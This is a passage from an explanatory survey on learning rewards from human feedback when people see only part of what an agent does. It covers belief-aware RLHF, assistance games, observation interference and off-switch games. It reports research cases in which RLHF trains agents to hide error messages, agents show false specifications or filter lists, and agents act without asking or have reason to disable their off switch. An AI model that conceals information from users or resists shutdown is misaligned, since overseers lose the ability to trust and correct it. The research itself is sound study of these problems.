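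In the warning example, the person eventually sees something that distinguishes the two outcomes. In longer tasks, the person doesn't always need to see such evidence, because the same states occur in several runs. Lang and colleagues prove that these repeated states remove the ambiguity in the NumPy example, where an empty log could mean either that the agent installed NumPy quietly or that it stopped after Python.

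The program can first compare the returns of two runs that she can identify from the log, one in which the agent stops at once and one in which it tries to install NumPy before Python and fails. The difference is the loss from a failed attempt. The program then adds that loss to the return of a third identifiable run, in which NumPy fails after Python is installed, to get the return of stopping after Python. Her estimate for the empty log is a weighted average of that return and the return of a quiet success, so the program can solve for the return of a quiet success.

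The subtraction works only if a failed attempt is equally bad in both places, which follows from assuming that each reward depends on a single state. If a failure annoys her more after a promising start, the program will get the wrong answer.

The CUDA example remains ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and each kind of success involves a state that occurs in no other run. The person's choices therefore determine only the average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely she thinks each kind of success is. A reward function that fits all her feedback could give an enormous reward to success with errors suppressed, and an agent trained on it would learn to suppress them.

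Lang and colleagues tested a belief-aware version of RLHF in these two examples, giving it the simulated person's exact beliefs. They set r, the penalty for concealment or unwanted output, to 1.

| Example and chance of success | Her reading of a log that is silent about the second package | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | hidden failure, probability 0.5 | hides errors | hides errors | installs normally |
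| CUDA, 10% | hidden failure, probability 0.9 | installs normally | stops | stops |
| NumPy, 50% | quiet success, probability 0.9 | stops | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | quiet success, probability 0.1 | uses detailed output | installs quietly | installs quietly |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four cases, and the standard method found it in none. The ambiguity remains in the first two rows, so the belief-aware method's failure in the first fits the theory, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second to luck. The theorem therefore predicts only the two NumPy successes. The method worked with exact choice probabilities and a handful of possible runs, so the test shows that the correction can work but not that it would be practical.

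Knowing the person's beliefs can even lead to a worse policy than the standard method would. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which this happens with some of the return functions that fit the feedback. They suggest looking for learning methods that act cautiously when several return functions fit.

### If the program is slightly wrong about her beliefs

No program will know a real person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors are tolerable if the ambiguity vanishes. When the program's belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred return function is at most

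ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true return function and Q depends on B and Γ. Halving the error in the assumed beliefs halves this bound. A bound on the loss from following the resulting policy follows from it.

In the example with the warning, suppose the program assumes that a short listing without a warning leaves her 1/2 sure that the links are intact, when she is 5/9 sure. It will then infer a return of about 4.7 for intact links instead of 4, but this error has no important effect.

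However, Q can be very large if her beliefs hardly vary. Suppose there is no warning, but the short listing comes in two formats. She believes that the links are intact with probability 0.52 after seeing one format and 0.48 after the other. The two estimates, 1.12 and 0.88, are still enough to solve for both returns, so the ambiguity vanishes. But if the program assumes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, it infers returns of 7 and −5 instead of 4 and −2. If it assumes 0.49 and 0.51, an error of three percentage points in each, it infers −5 and 7, and the agent will break links on purpose.

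### Describing beliefs with features

For any realistic task, the belief matrix would be too large to write down, and people don't hold such detailed beliefs anyway. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a belief as a short list of features, such as how tidy the folder is and how many links the agent has broken. Each feature is weighted by how much the person likes it. The true return of a run is the weighted sum of its actual features, while her feedback reflects the same sum over the features she *believes* it has.

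Suppose a person values a tidy folder at 2 and each broken link at −1. She sees a tidy folder and wrongly believes that the agent has broken three links, so she rates the result at −1. A program that doesn't account for her belief will learn to avoid a good clean-up, but one that is given her belief can infer from her rating how much she minds broken links, even though none are broken. If she never suspected a broken link, her feedback would contain no information about how much she minds them.

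Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the person's feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return function. One sufficient condition is that every list of features that can really occur is a linear combination of the lists the person believes in across all observations. The return function can be recovered even if the person's beliefs are wrong, as long as they vary enough and the program has an accurate model of them.

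Designers don't know which features a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A model *covers* the true belief model if it can represent every return function, and the matching feedback, that the true model allows. A complete model that covers the true one can replace it when the program infers the return function. They prove that a model covers the true one if a linear map translates the model's features into the person's in a way that agrees with her beliefs about each observation. A large set of features makes coverage easier to achieve, but the feedback then has to determine more weights.

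To build a covering belief model in practice, Lang and Forré propose adapting a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. They note that the translation in their theorem resembles the linear maps researchers have found from language models' internal representations to features that people can interpret. If a foundation model represents the concepts a person uses, its internal representations might supply the features for a covering belief model.

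They call the proposal preliminary, and their paper includes no experiment on it. A test would have to show that the representations match what a person believes about an observation, including her mistakes. A network that correctly recognizes an intact link may have no ready representation of her suspicion that the link is broken. The poker example raises a similar difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Alice's decision procedure would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only to someone who already knew what the procedure's variables stood for.

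### Wrong beliefs about what comes next

A person can also see everything that happened and still be wrong about what it will lead to. This matters when she compares short fragments of behaviour, as people often do in RLHF. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Fragment A takes one step and ends at the left edge of a grid, while fragment B takes two steps towards the treasure. The rewards within the fragments total −1 for A and −2 for B, yet most people would prefer B. Someone who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right might prefer A.

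Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people judge a fragment by its *bootstrapped return*, which adds an estimate V of the future to the rewards so far:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

V can be any function of the last state, so it can represent mistaken expectations. The program learns r and V together from the person's choices, then trains the agent on r alone. If two fragments end in the same state, V cancels out and the person's preference depends only on r. Comparisons between fragments with different endings then provide information about V. If the person wrongly believes that the left edge is close to the treasure, the program can attribute her preference for A to a high V there, without adding a reward for standing at the edge.

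Marklund and Van Roy's *alignment theorem* states that if a pair (r, V) reproduces all of a person's preferences between fragments, then the reward function r correctly ranks whole futures. The theorem requires that some reward function represent her preferences over infinitely long futures, and that she compare fragments by imagining a particular continuation of each. The starting point must also eventually stop affecting what happens in the imagined world. Someone who imagines that a deleted draft stays lost forever violates this last requirement, although Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states can restore the result in some cases.

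An experiment tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The program recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning took longer when the choices depended more on expectations about the future. Using only pairs of fragments that ended in the same state sped up learning.

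### When the model of choice is wrong

Every method in this section assumes a rule for how the person chooses. Lang and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for the point that a wrong rule can lead to wrong conclusions about her reward function. Marklund and Van Roy work out when this happens for three rules, based on the bootstrapped return, the *partial return* and the *cumulative advantage*. The partial return counts only the rewards within a fragment. The cumulative advantage adds up how much worse the person thinks each action was than the best one available at the time.

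The table shows whether unlimited choices lead to a reward function that matches her preferences. For the second row, Marklund and Van Roy assume that the program has an accurate model of how the environment works.

| How she really chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
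| Cumulative advantage | only if her beliefs are correct | only if her beliefs are correct | only if her beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

In a world with two states, a program can go wrong even when the person has made no mistake. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving to the bad state gives zero. In the bad state, every action gives a reward of -1. The agent should therefore stay in the good state. But a person who judges single steps by their immediate reward will tend to prefer moving, because its reward is higher. If the program interprets her preference as a judgment of advantage, it infers that moving is better in the long run, and the agent moves to the bad state.

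The program that assumes bootstrapped returns avoids this error because it can set V to zero everywhere, which turns its model into the partial-return model. That flexibility doesn't help when a person judges by advantage and is wrong about the environment. Her choices then reflect which actions she thinks are best, and all three programs can wrongly attribute the effects of her false beliefs to her preferences.

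## How should the agent behave when each side knows things the other does not?

A program that infers a person's objective usually treats her beliefs as given. In an assistance game, the person can also inform the agent through her actions, and the agent can change what she knows by affecting what she sees. An agent that shares her objective exactly and reasons correctly would use that influence only for her benefit, but this can still mean hiding things from her.

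### Teaching by doing the job slightly worse

When both parties see the whole state, the person only needs to communicate θ. In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.

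A robot that expects her to work as if alone would conclude from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is worthwhile whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), whereas someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

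Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching on a larger problem with a simulated person. The person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward of each square depended on 3 or 10 features. In one condition, the person steered straight for the highest reward and stayed there. In the other, she balanced the reward along her path against how well the path would convey θ to the robot's learning algorithm. In the example they show, the path chosen to also convey θ visits both areas of high reward, while the direct path reveals only one.

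They ran both conditions on 500 random values of θ. The robot lost less reward after a teaching demonstration, and its estimate of θ was also better on two other measures. It did best when it assumed the simulated person was moderately rational. If it assumed she moved at random, it learned nothing from her path, and if it assumed she was perfectly rational, many values of θ predicted the same path. She also knew which learning algorithm the robot was running, an advantage few users have.

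That robot did not know the person was teaching. When Malik and colleagues solved larger games for both parties at once, the person taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she got a higher return.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example of what a robot can miss if it assumes that the person it is helping acts as if she were alone. The person and the robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks already stand on top of each other. She wants one of two shapes. For the first, the next block has to go at the side. The second needs one more block at the side and one on top, in either order. A perfectly rational person working alone would therefore place the next block at the side every time if she wanted the first shape and half the time if she wanted the second. Under that assumption, seeing her place a block at the side only doubles the robot's odds in favour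 of the first shape.

If the robot starts out 25% sure of the first shape, a block at the side raises this to 40%, so the robot finishes the second shape. A block on top would also lead to the second shape, so a person who wants the first shape has no way to get it. The same happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the first shape is below one third.

A robot that expects the person to teach it avoids this. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would start with the block on top, because that move fits no other goal. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the first shape.

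This helps only if people teach. Suppose 75% of people want the second shape and everyone acts as if alone. The robot that expects teaching then builds the wrong shape 37.5% of the time, because half of the people who want the second shape start at the side. The other robot always builds the second shape and is wrong 25% of the time. The paper's answer is that expecting teaching gives the person more control over the result, whether or not she meant to teach. That helps someone who learns how the robot reacts, but a first-time user may get the wrong shape more often.

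### What counts as interfering with her observations

An agent with private observations may also have something to communicate. In the installation examples, training by human feedback taught an agent to hide error messages. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistance game in which the best agent reveals them. The agent installs CUDA on a machine where logging is switched off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should not run it, because the average result would be −0.5. If the agent first switches logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The agent shares her reward, so it switches logging on.

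To find out whether such an agent would ever do the opposite, Emmons and colleagues define interference by comparing signals. Signal A is *at most as informative* as signal B if someone could produce A from B, possibly by adding random noise, without knowing the state of the world. A is strictly less informative if it is also impossible to produce B from A in this way. An agent's action is *observation-interfering* if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the person a strictly more informative signal.

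In the folder case, suppose the assistant can list the archived drafts with or without a column showing how many links each has. Deleting the column turns the full list into the shorter one, but nobody could restore the column from the shorter list. If the two lists are otherwise equivalent, leaving out the column is interference. If counting the links took an hour of the person's time, the two actions would have different rewards and the definition would not apply.

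Emmons and colleagues call this interference and not deception, because a person who knows the agent's policy can still form calibrated beliefs.

### Hiding the packages that won't work

Suppose a person asks her computer for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Only some of the ten versions are available, and some of those will not work with her other software. The agent knows which versions are compatible, and the list shows her which are available. The agent can remove any versions from the list before she sees it, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. All of these except removing nothing are observation-interfering.

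The person earns 1 if she installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, a complete list gives her a one in four chance of choosing it. If the agent removes the incompatible versions, every remaining version works, so she can pick any of them without looking for a hidden message in the list. Emmons and colleagues show that in every optimal policy pair for this game, the agent takes interfering actions.

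The agent interferes here because it knows something useful and has no other way to tell the person. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the agent has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, there is at least one optimal policy pair in which the agent never interferes.

The proof of the first result starts from an optimal pair in which the agent does interfere, and replaces each interfering action with its more informative counterpart. The person now receives a better signal, but she can mentally degrade it to what she would have seen before and act as she did then. The actions and rewards stay the same, so the new pair is also optimal. To do this, she needs to know when the agent would have interfered, which she can work out if the agent has no private information. With a free channel, the agent sends her everything it observes, and the same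 argument applies.

### How less information can inform her more

A classic result in decision theory is that free information never hurts a lone decision-maker on average, because she can always ignore it. The package list example seems to contradict this, because the person does better when the agent removes entries from the list.

The contradiction disappears when we judge the agent's whole policy instead of each action. The filtered list is less informative than a complete one if she knows only that the agent has removed some entries. But if she knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can conclude that every remaining entry is both available and compatible. A complete list would show only availability, so she could not derive the filtered list from it.

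Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the agent could follow a different rule with the same effect on the world and on reward that gives the person strictly more informative observations, assuming she knows the rule. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the agent's policy does not interfere in this sense. This extends the classic result to two parties who share an objective.

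In the proof, the person can again degrade a better signal in her head. However, for every policy there might be a still more informative one. Emmons and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing, at each step, the optimal rule that leaves the person least uncertain about the state of the world.

In one example, a display shows a person a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The agent knows more about the temperature and can replace the number with its own estimate. Taken by itself, each replacement is an interfering action, because a number that would appear whatever the weather gives the person no information about it. But if the person knows that the agent always shows its estimate, she learns more from the display than she would from the random number.

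The definition for policies also covers cases where nothing appears to be hidden. Suppose the agent knows that a door is locked. Trying the handle in front of the person would show her this without changing the door. If the agent leaves the handle alone, it withholds that information, so its policy may interfere even though it has tampered with nothing.

### A false choice that reveals a real preference

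The agent may also interfere to learn something from the person. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, she chooses one of two computers on a cluster to run a job. She cares a little whether the processor is made by AMD or Intel, and a lot whether the computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs). The agent knows neither preference, and later it has to choose between a GPU computer and a CPU computer for her.

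Suppose both computers on offer today are CPU machines, one with each make of processor. She earns 1 now if she gets the make she prefers, and 10 later if the agent picks the right kind of computer. If the agent shows her the true specifications and she simply picks her favourite, it learns which make she prefers but nothing about GPUs. If it makes one of the two look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals the preference that matters later. With even odds on each preference and no discounting, the average returns are:

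| What the agent shows | How she chooses | Return now | Return later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True specifications | picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One machine falsely shown as GPU | picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True specifications | picks the first machine to signal "GPU", the second to signal "CPU" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True specifications | picks her favourite and sends a free message about GPUs | 1 | 10 | 11 |

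The third row shows why this case doesn't contradict the theorems about optimal pairs. An optimal pair without interference exists, but it requires the person to use her choice of machine as a code, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. They say that a person *acts naively* if she takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect the state of the world. The agent's best response to a naive person is to interfere, and this is interference even when the whole policy is judged. A channel from the agent to the person doesn't help, because the person is the one who has the missing information. They prove that with free channels in both directions, some optimal pair has a naive person and no interference.

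The payoffs in this example include no penalty for being misled. In the table, the false display is worth 4.5 more than the plain true one. If her dislike of being misled outweighed that difference, an agent that knew this would show her the true display. The conclusion that a well-aligned agent should invent a GPU machine therefore depends on the designer having left this dislike out of the reward function, which is the kind of omission value learning was supposed to guard against.

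### Sparing her a choice she might get wrong

In the third case, neither party has private information, but the person makes mistakes. She has to run a command with one of two options. One option is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent can show her the full manual, which identifies the better option and how much better it is, or a summary that identifies only the better option. Anyone with the manual could write the summary, so showing the summary is interference.

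She chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If she reads the manual and the better option is worth 7, she picks it with probability e⁷/(e⁷ + 1), or 99.9%. If it is worth 1, she picks it only 73% of the time. Her expected return is

½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 ≈ 3.86

With the summary, she knows only that the better option is worth 4 on average. She picks it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98.2%, and her expected return is

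4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93

The summary makes her slightly less reliable when the stakes are high but much more reliable when they are low. Emmons and colleagues show that for every positive β, some game has this feature, since multiplying all the rewards has the same effect as multiplying β. Their earlier theorem about agents without private information does not rule this out, because it assumes that the person plays optimally. Someone who follows the Boltzmann formula can't read the manual and ignore the figures the way an optimal player could.

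The effect depends on how erratic she is. In this example, the manual is better when β is below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, a sufficiently erratic person does at least as well with more information. They find the opposite for very reliable people, provided the information concerns only how much better the best option is, not which option is best. The summary's advantage in this example is small, at most about 0.09, and shrinks towards zero as she becomes perfectly reliable.

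The formula has no term for length, although Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual. The gain comes entirely from the assumption that people choose carelessly when they know that little is at stake. Real users may well do better with summaries because they are short, but showing this would require a different model and evidence from people.

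### Choosing one of five products

Emmons and colleagues use a simulation to measure the loss from interference when it also destroys information that only the person has. The person picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. She can see only the first attribute, and the agent can see the second attribute for some of the products. The agent hides a fixed number of products, and she chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula, using only the attribute she sees. The agent's best plan is to hide the products with the lowest second attribute, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

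They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. In the first set, the agent saw the second attribute of two products, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When the person chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four products, which amounted to choosing for her. As she became more rational, hiding products did more harm because it took away options she could have judged well.

In the second set, the agent saw the second attribute of from none to all five products. When it saw none, every extra hidden product lowered the average payoff, which is consistent with the theorem about private information. The more it saw, the more products were worth hiding, up to a limit.

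One can calculate the averages exactly for a person who always picks the best product she can see:

| Products hidden | Agent sees no second attributes | Agent sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the two could add their numbers, they would pick the best product every time and earn about 1.48. Hiding two or three products therefore achieves a little over half of the gain from full communication.

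The simulation uses a formula for the person throughout, and the formula includes no reasoning about why a product is missing. The two trends show how the trade-off works in one small game, and Emmons and colleagues leave open whether the trends hold in other games.

### When messages take effort

If messages took no time or effort, they would remove the need for interference in the package and cluster examples, but real messages take time to write and read. In the cluster example, the best plan with an effortless message is worth only 0.5 more than the false display, so the false display is better again if the time and effort saved are worth more than 0.5 to her. Emmons and colleagues accept that communication takes time and effort and that the two parties will sometimes misunderstand each other, so they expect interference to matter even where an agent can send text messages. One question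 may settle many later choices, though, and the time it takes is then spread over all of them.

*Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) has the agent account for the effort of communication when it plans. For example, a rescue worker has to find a medical kit somewhere on one floor of a building. A robot that knows the kit's location puts the kit in a wagon, shows her the contents and leaves the wagon in a particular room. The robot has to make its help recognizable, because if it did not show her the kit, she would not know that the kit had moved and would go on searching every room.

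The robot looks for a plan that minimizes

αk + (1 − α)C

where k is the number of steps it takes before she can start, C is the change in her own costs compared with working alone, and α sets the balance between them. C has to be negative, she has to be able to recognize the saving, and k has to stay below a limit. To meet these conditions, the robot may reveal some facts and hide details that would only complicate her planning. Kulkarni and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the robot already knows her goal and how she plans. They also leave out attention, so in their model she never looks away while the robot is showing her the wagon.

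### When there is no agreed code

Messages and signals also need a shared meaning. In the cluster example, using the first machine to signal "GPU" earns 10.5 if both parties know the code. If she uses it and the agent doesn't notice, they earn 5.5, less than the 6 she would get by picking her favourite. If the agent reads the code backwards, it picks the wrong computer every time and they earn 0.5. Both versions of the code are equally good, so neither party can deduce which one the other will use.

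*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies whether two parties without a common language can develop such conventions through repeated play. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both then receive the same reward. The paper gives learning rules for both sides that, in the long run, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

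The person's rule keeps her policy stable, while the assistant's rule adapts quickly when she changes it. Without prior agreement, the average shortfall from the 63% mark falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a table that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds.

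This model is easier than the usual case in two ways. The assistant sees the reward after each round, which CIRL does not allow, and the person has to follow a demanding algorithm that computes a joint plan for both sides, which no ordinary user would do. An ordinary user relies on an existing convention, such as a natural language, and the theorem does not cover how well an assistant would learn that convention.

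### When she doesn't know the agent's policy

A good filter can help a person even if she doesn't know why entries are missing from the list, as the package example shows. But she may have private information that the agent hasn't considered. Suppose she plans to upgrade her other software tomorrow, which will make the newest CUDA version compatible. If the agent removes that version today and she assumes the list is complete, she will conclude that the version isn't available and give up on it. If she knows the filter's rule, she will realize that the version may be missing only because it is incompatible with her current software.

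Emmons and colleagues show that the human doesn't need to know the agent's policy for certain to have calibrated beliefs about the world. A calibrated probability distribution over the agent's possible policies is enough. If the agent changes its policy between rounds, knowing its first policy and its update rule is also enough. Few users could meet even these weaker conditions for software that changes with every release.

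She also cannot tell from a short list or a sparse log whether the agent left things out for her benefit or because training rewarded concealment. Emmons's dissertation, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, uses the framework of assistance games to study both possibilities, and also finds that partial observability makes it harder to design agents that let people switch them off. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the package example, the agent could state under the list that it has hidden three versions as incompatible, and include a button to show them. She could read this in a second and find the version she needs for tomorrow.

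## Will the agent let itself be overruled or switched off?

An override button gives a person control only if the agent leaves the button working. Most goals give an agent a reason to disable the button, because the agent can't finish its task if it is switched off. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the person's objective is enough to make an agent corrigible without a special rule.

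### Why an uncertain agent would wait

In their game, the agent is considering an action whose value to the person is u. She knows u, but the agent has only a probability distribution over u. The agent can act without asking, which earns u, switch itself off, which earns 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, she either allows the action, which earns u, or switches the agent off, which earns 0.

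A rational person allows the action whenever u is at least 0, so deferring has an expected return of

E[max(u, 0)]

Acting has an expected return of E[u]. For every value of u, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0, so deferring is never worse on average than acting or stopping. Deferring is strictly better than both if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a software assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking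 is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

The agent benefits from deferring to Alice because she is more likely to stop the action when it is bad for her. If something unrelated to u, such as lightning, determined whether the agent stayed on, the agent would do at least as well by either acting or switching itself off, whichever was better. An agent that treats a person's shutdown order as a random fault therefore has no reason to keep its off switch working.

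Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who knows the spread of preferences among customers and builds an agent that gets a noisy estimate of each customer's preference. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

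### When she errs or asking has a price

Suppose the action is worth either x or −x to the person, and the agent gives probability p to x. She makes the right choice with probability r in both cases. Acting earns (2p − 1)x on average, while deferring earns prx − (1 − p)(1 − r)x. The difference is

(r − p)x

An agent that leans towards acting should therefore defer to the human as long as her chance of being right is higher than its confidence that it should act. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and x = 3, she is right 95.3% of the time, so an agent that is 97% sure should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Unlike the toddler, the car knows what it is supposed to do, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

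They also derive the advantage of deferring for an agent whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(u) is the probability that she allows an action worth u, π′(u) is the slope of that function, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on u, and it is large when the agent is uncertain and she responds strongly to differences in value. The second term is what the agent would lose if she overrode it at random.

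*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result for an agent that estimates a human's utilities from her signals. If her rationality is limited, the agent must be uncertain about her utilities to leave its off switch enabled, though uncertainty may not be enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that, in practice, an agent defers less when it is too certain, but too much uncertainty makes it inefficient.

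Even a small chance of a misleading answer can tip the balance. Return to the hotel with values from −10 to 90, and suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she misjudges what she wants. Asking and then obeying now earns

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below the 40 for booking at once when ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth points out that Rob still never loses by listening if he can ignore the answer. At ε = 2%, there is still a 16% chance that Alice wants the hotel after she says no. Booking would gain her 45 on average if she does and lose her only 5 if she doesn't, so Rob would book anyway. Learning from Alice therefore means obeying her when her answers are always right, but it may not when she can make mistakes.

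Some agents might not even want information from humans. The standard theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't sure it will update correctly may also avoid information, and exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems. These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often an agent would refuse to defer.

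In the hotel example without errors, Rob should also skip the question if asking reduces the return by more than 0.5. A guarantee that he will always ask therefore requires that asking never reduce the return.

Neth thinks dependence on the agent's prior beliefs undermines the purpose of the game. If people sometimes give misleading answers, designers who can't write down the right reward function have to choose a good prior instead, which may be just as hard.

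### When deferring throws away what the agent knows

In the original game, the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the agent each make private observations. The best plan may then require the agent to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

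In one of their examples, she wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which she knows and the agent doesn't. The agent has a piece of code that works only on one version, and it knows which, while she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these returns, and not running it earns 0:

| Her operating system | Legacy code, made for 1.0 | Modern code, made for 2.0 |
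|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always defers. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 to her on average. On version 2.0 she should agree, because it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The average return over the whole game is therefore 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and deferring only when the code is modern. She keeps the same rule. Legacy code then always runs, for a total payoff of 3 − 1 = 2 over its two cases, and modern code runs only on version 2.0, for a payoff of 5. The average over all four cases is 7/4. The agent does better because she can no longer refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it works.

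Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal policy pair. In this game, she doesn't need to infer anything from whether the agent asks, because she would make the same choices by considering only her own version number. Acting alone on legacy code would still be the agent's best response.

The original result still holds in a more general form. If the agent's observations add nothing to hers, some optimal pair of policies has the agent always defer, and in the reverse case some optimal pair has it never defer. Both results hold even if neither side knows the full state of the world. The better-informed side can make the decision because the other has no useful information to add.

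### Why more information can mean less deference

One might expect the agent to defer more as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Her operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of her version number, and the agent sees only the type of code. Under the best plan, the agent always defers to her and she agrees to run the code only if she has version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If she sees the full number, the best plan's average rises to 4/3, but the agent runs type A code without asking her.

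The change comes from her decision on version 1.1. When she sees only the first digit, she refuses on that version. If the agent has type A code and defers, the returns over the three versions total 3, compared with 2 if it acts alone. Once she can recognize version 1.1, she agrees on it, because the code is worth 0.5 there on average. But type A code loses 2 on that version, so deferring now returns a total of only 1. The agent therefore does better by acting alone, even though she is better informed.

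Making the agent less informed can also reduce deference. Gaining or losing information generally changes the situations in which the agent and the human can arrange for the action to go ahead. Under the best arrangement, the agent's decision to wait may signal what it has seen, and that signal may work best if the agent waits less often.

Exchanging messages doesn't always make the agent defer more either. If the agent can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In the file-deletion game, it would only have to name the type of code, and she would then allow exactly the code that works, for an average payoff of 2. But if she told the agent her version number instead, it could earn the same 2 without ever deferring. Garber and colleagues construct games with a limited set of messages in which giving the agent one extra message changes it from always deferring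 to almost never deferring. In other games, giving her fewer messages reduces deference.

More information or communication never lowers the return of an optimal pair, but Garber and colleagues argue that less deference can still matter because the payoffs may not include everything a person cares about. She may mind being bypassed, for example, or worry that the agent's reading of the code is wrong. Their examples are small games built to prove a point, which leaves open how often such effects occur in practice.

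### A reward function with the wrong sign

So far, the agent may not know the person's objective, but its list of possible objectives includes the right one. Carey drops this assumption. In his example, the agent can take a safe option worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth

2 − 52θ

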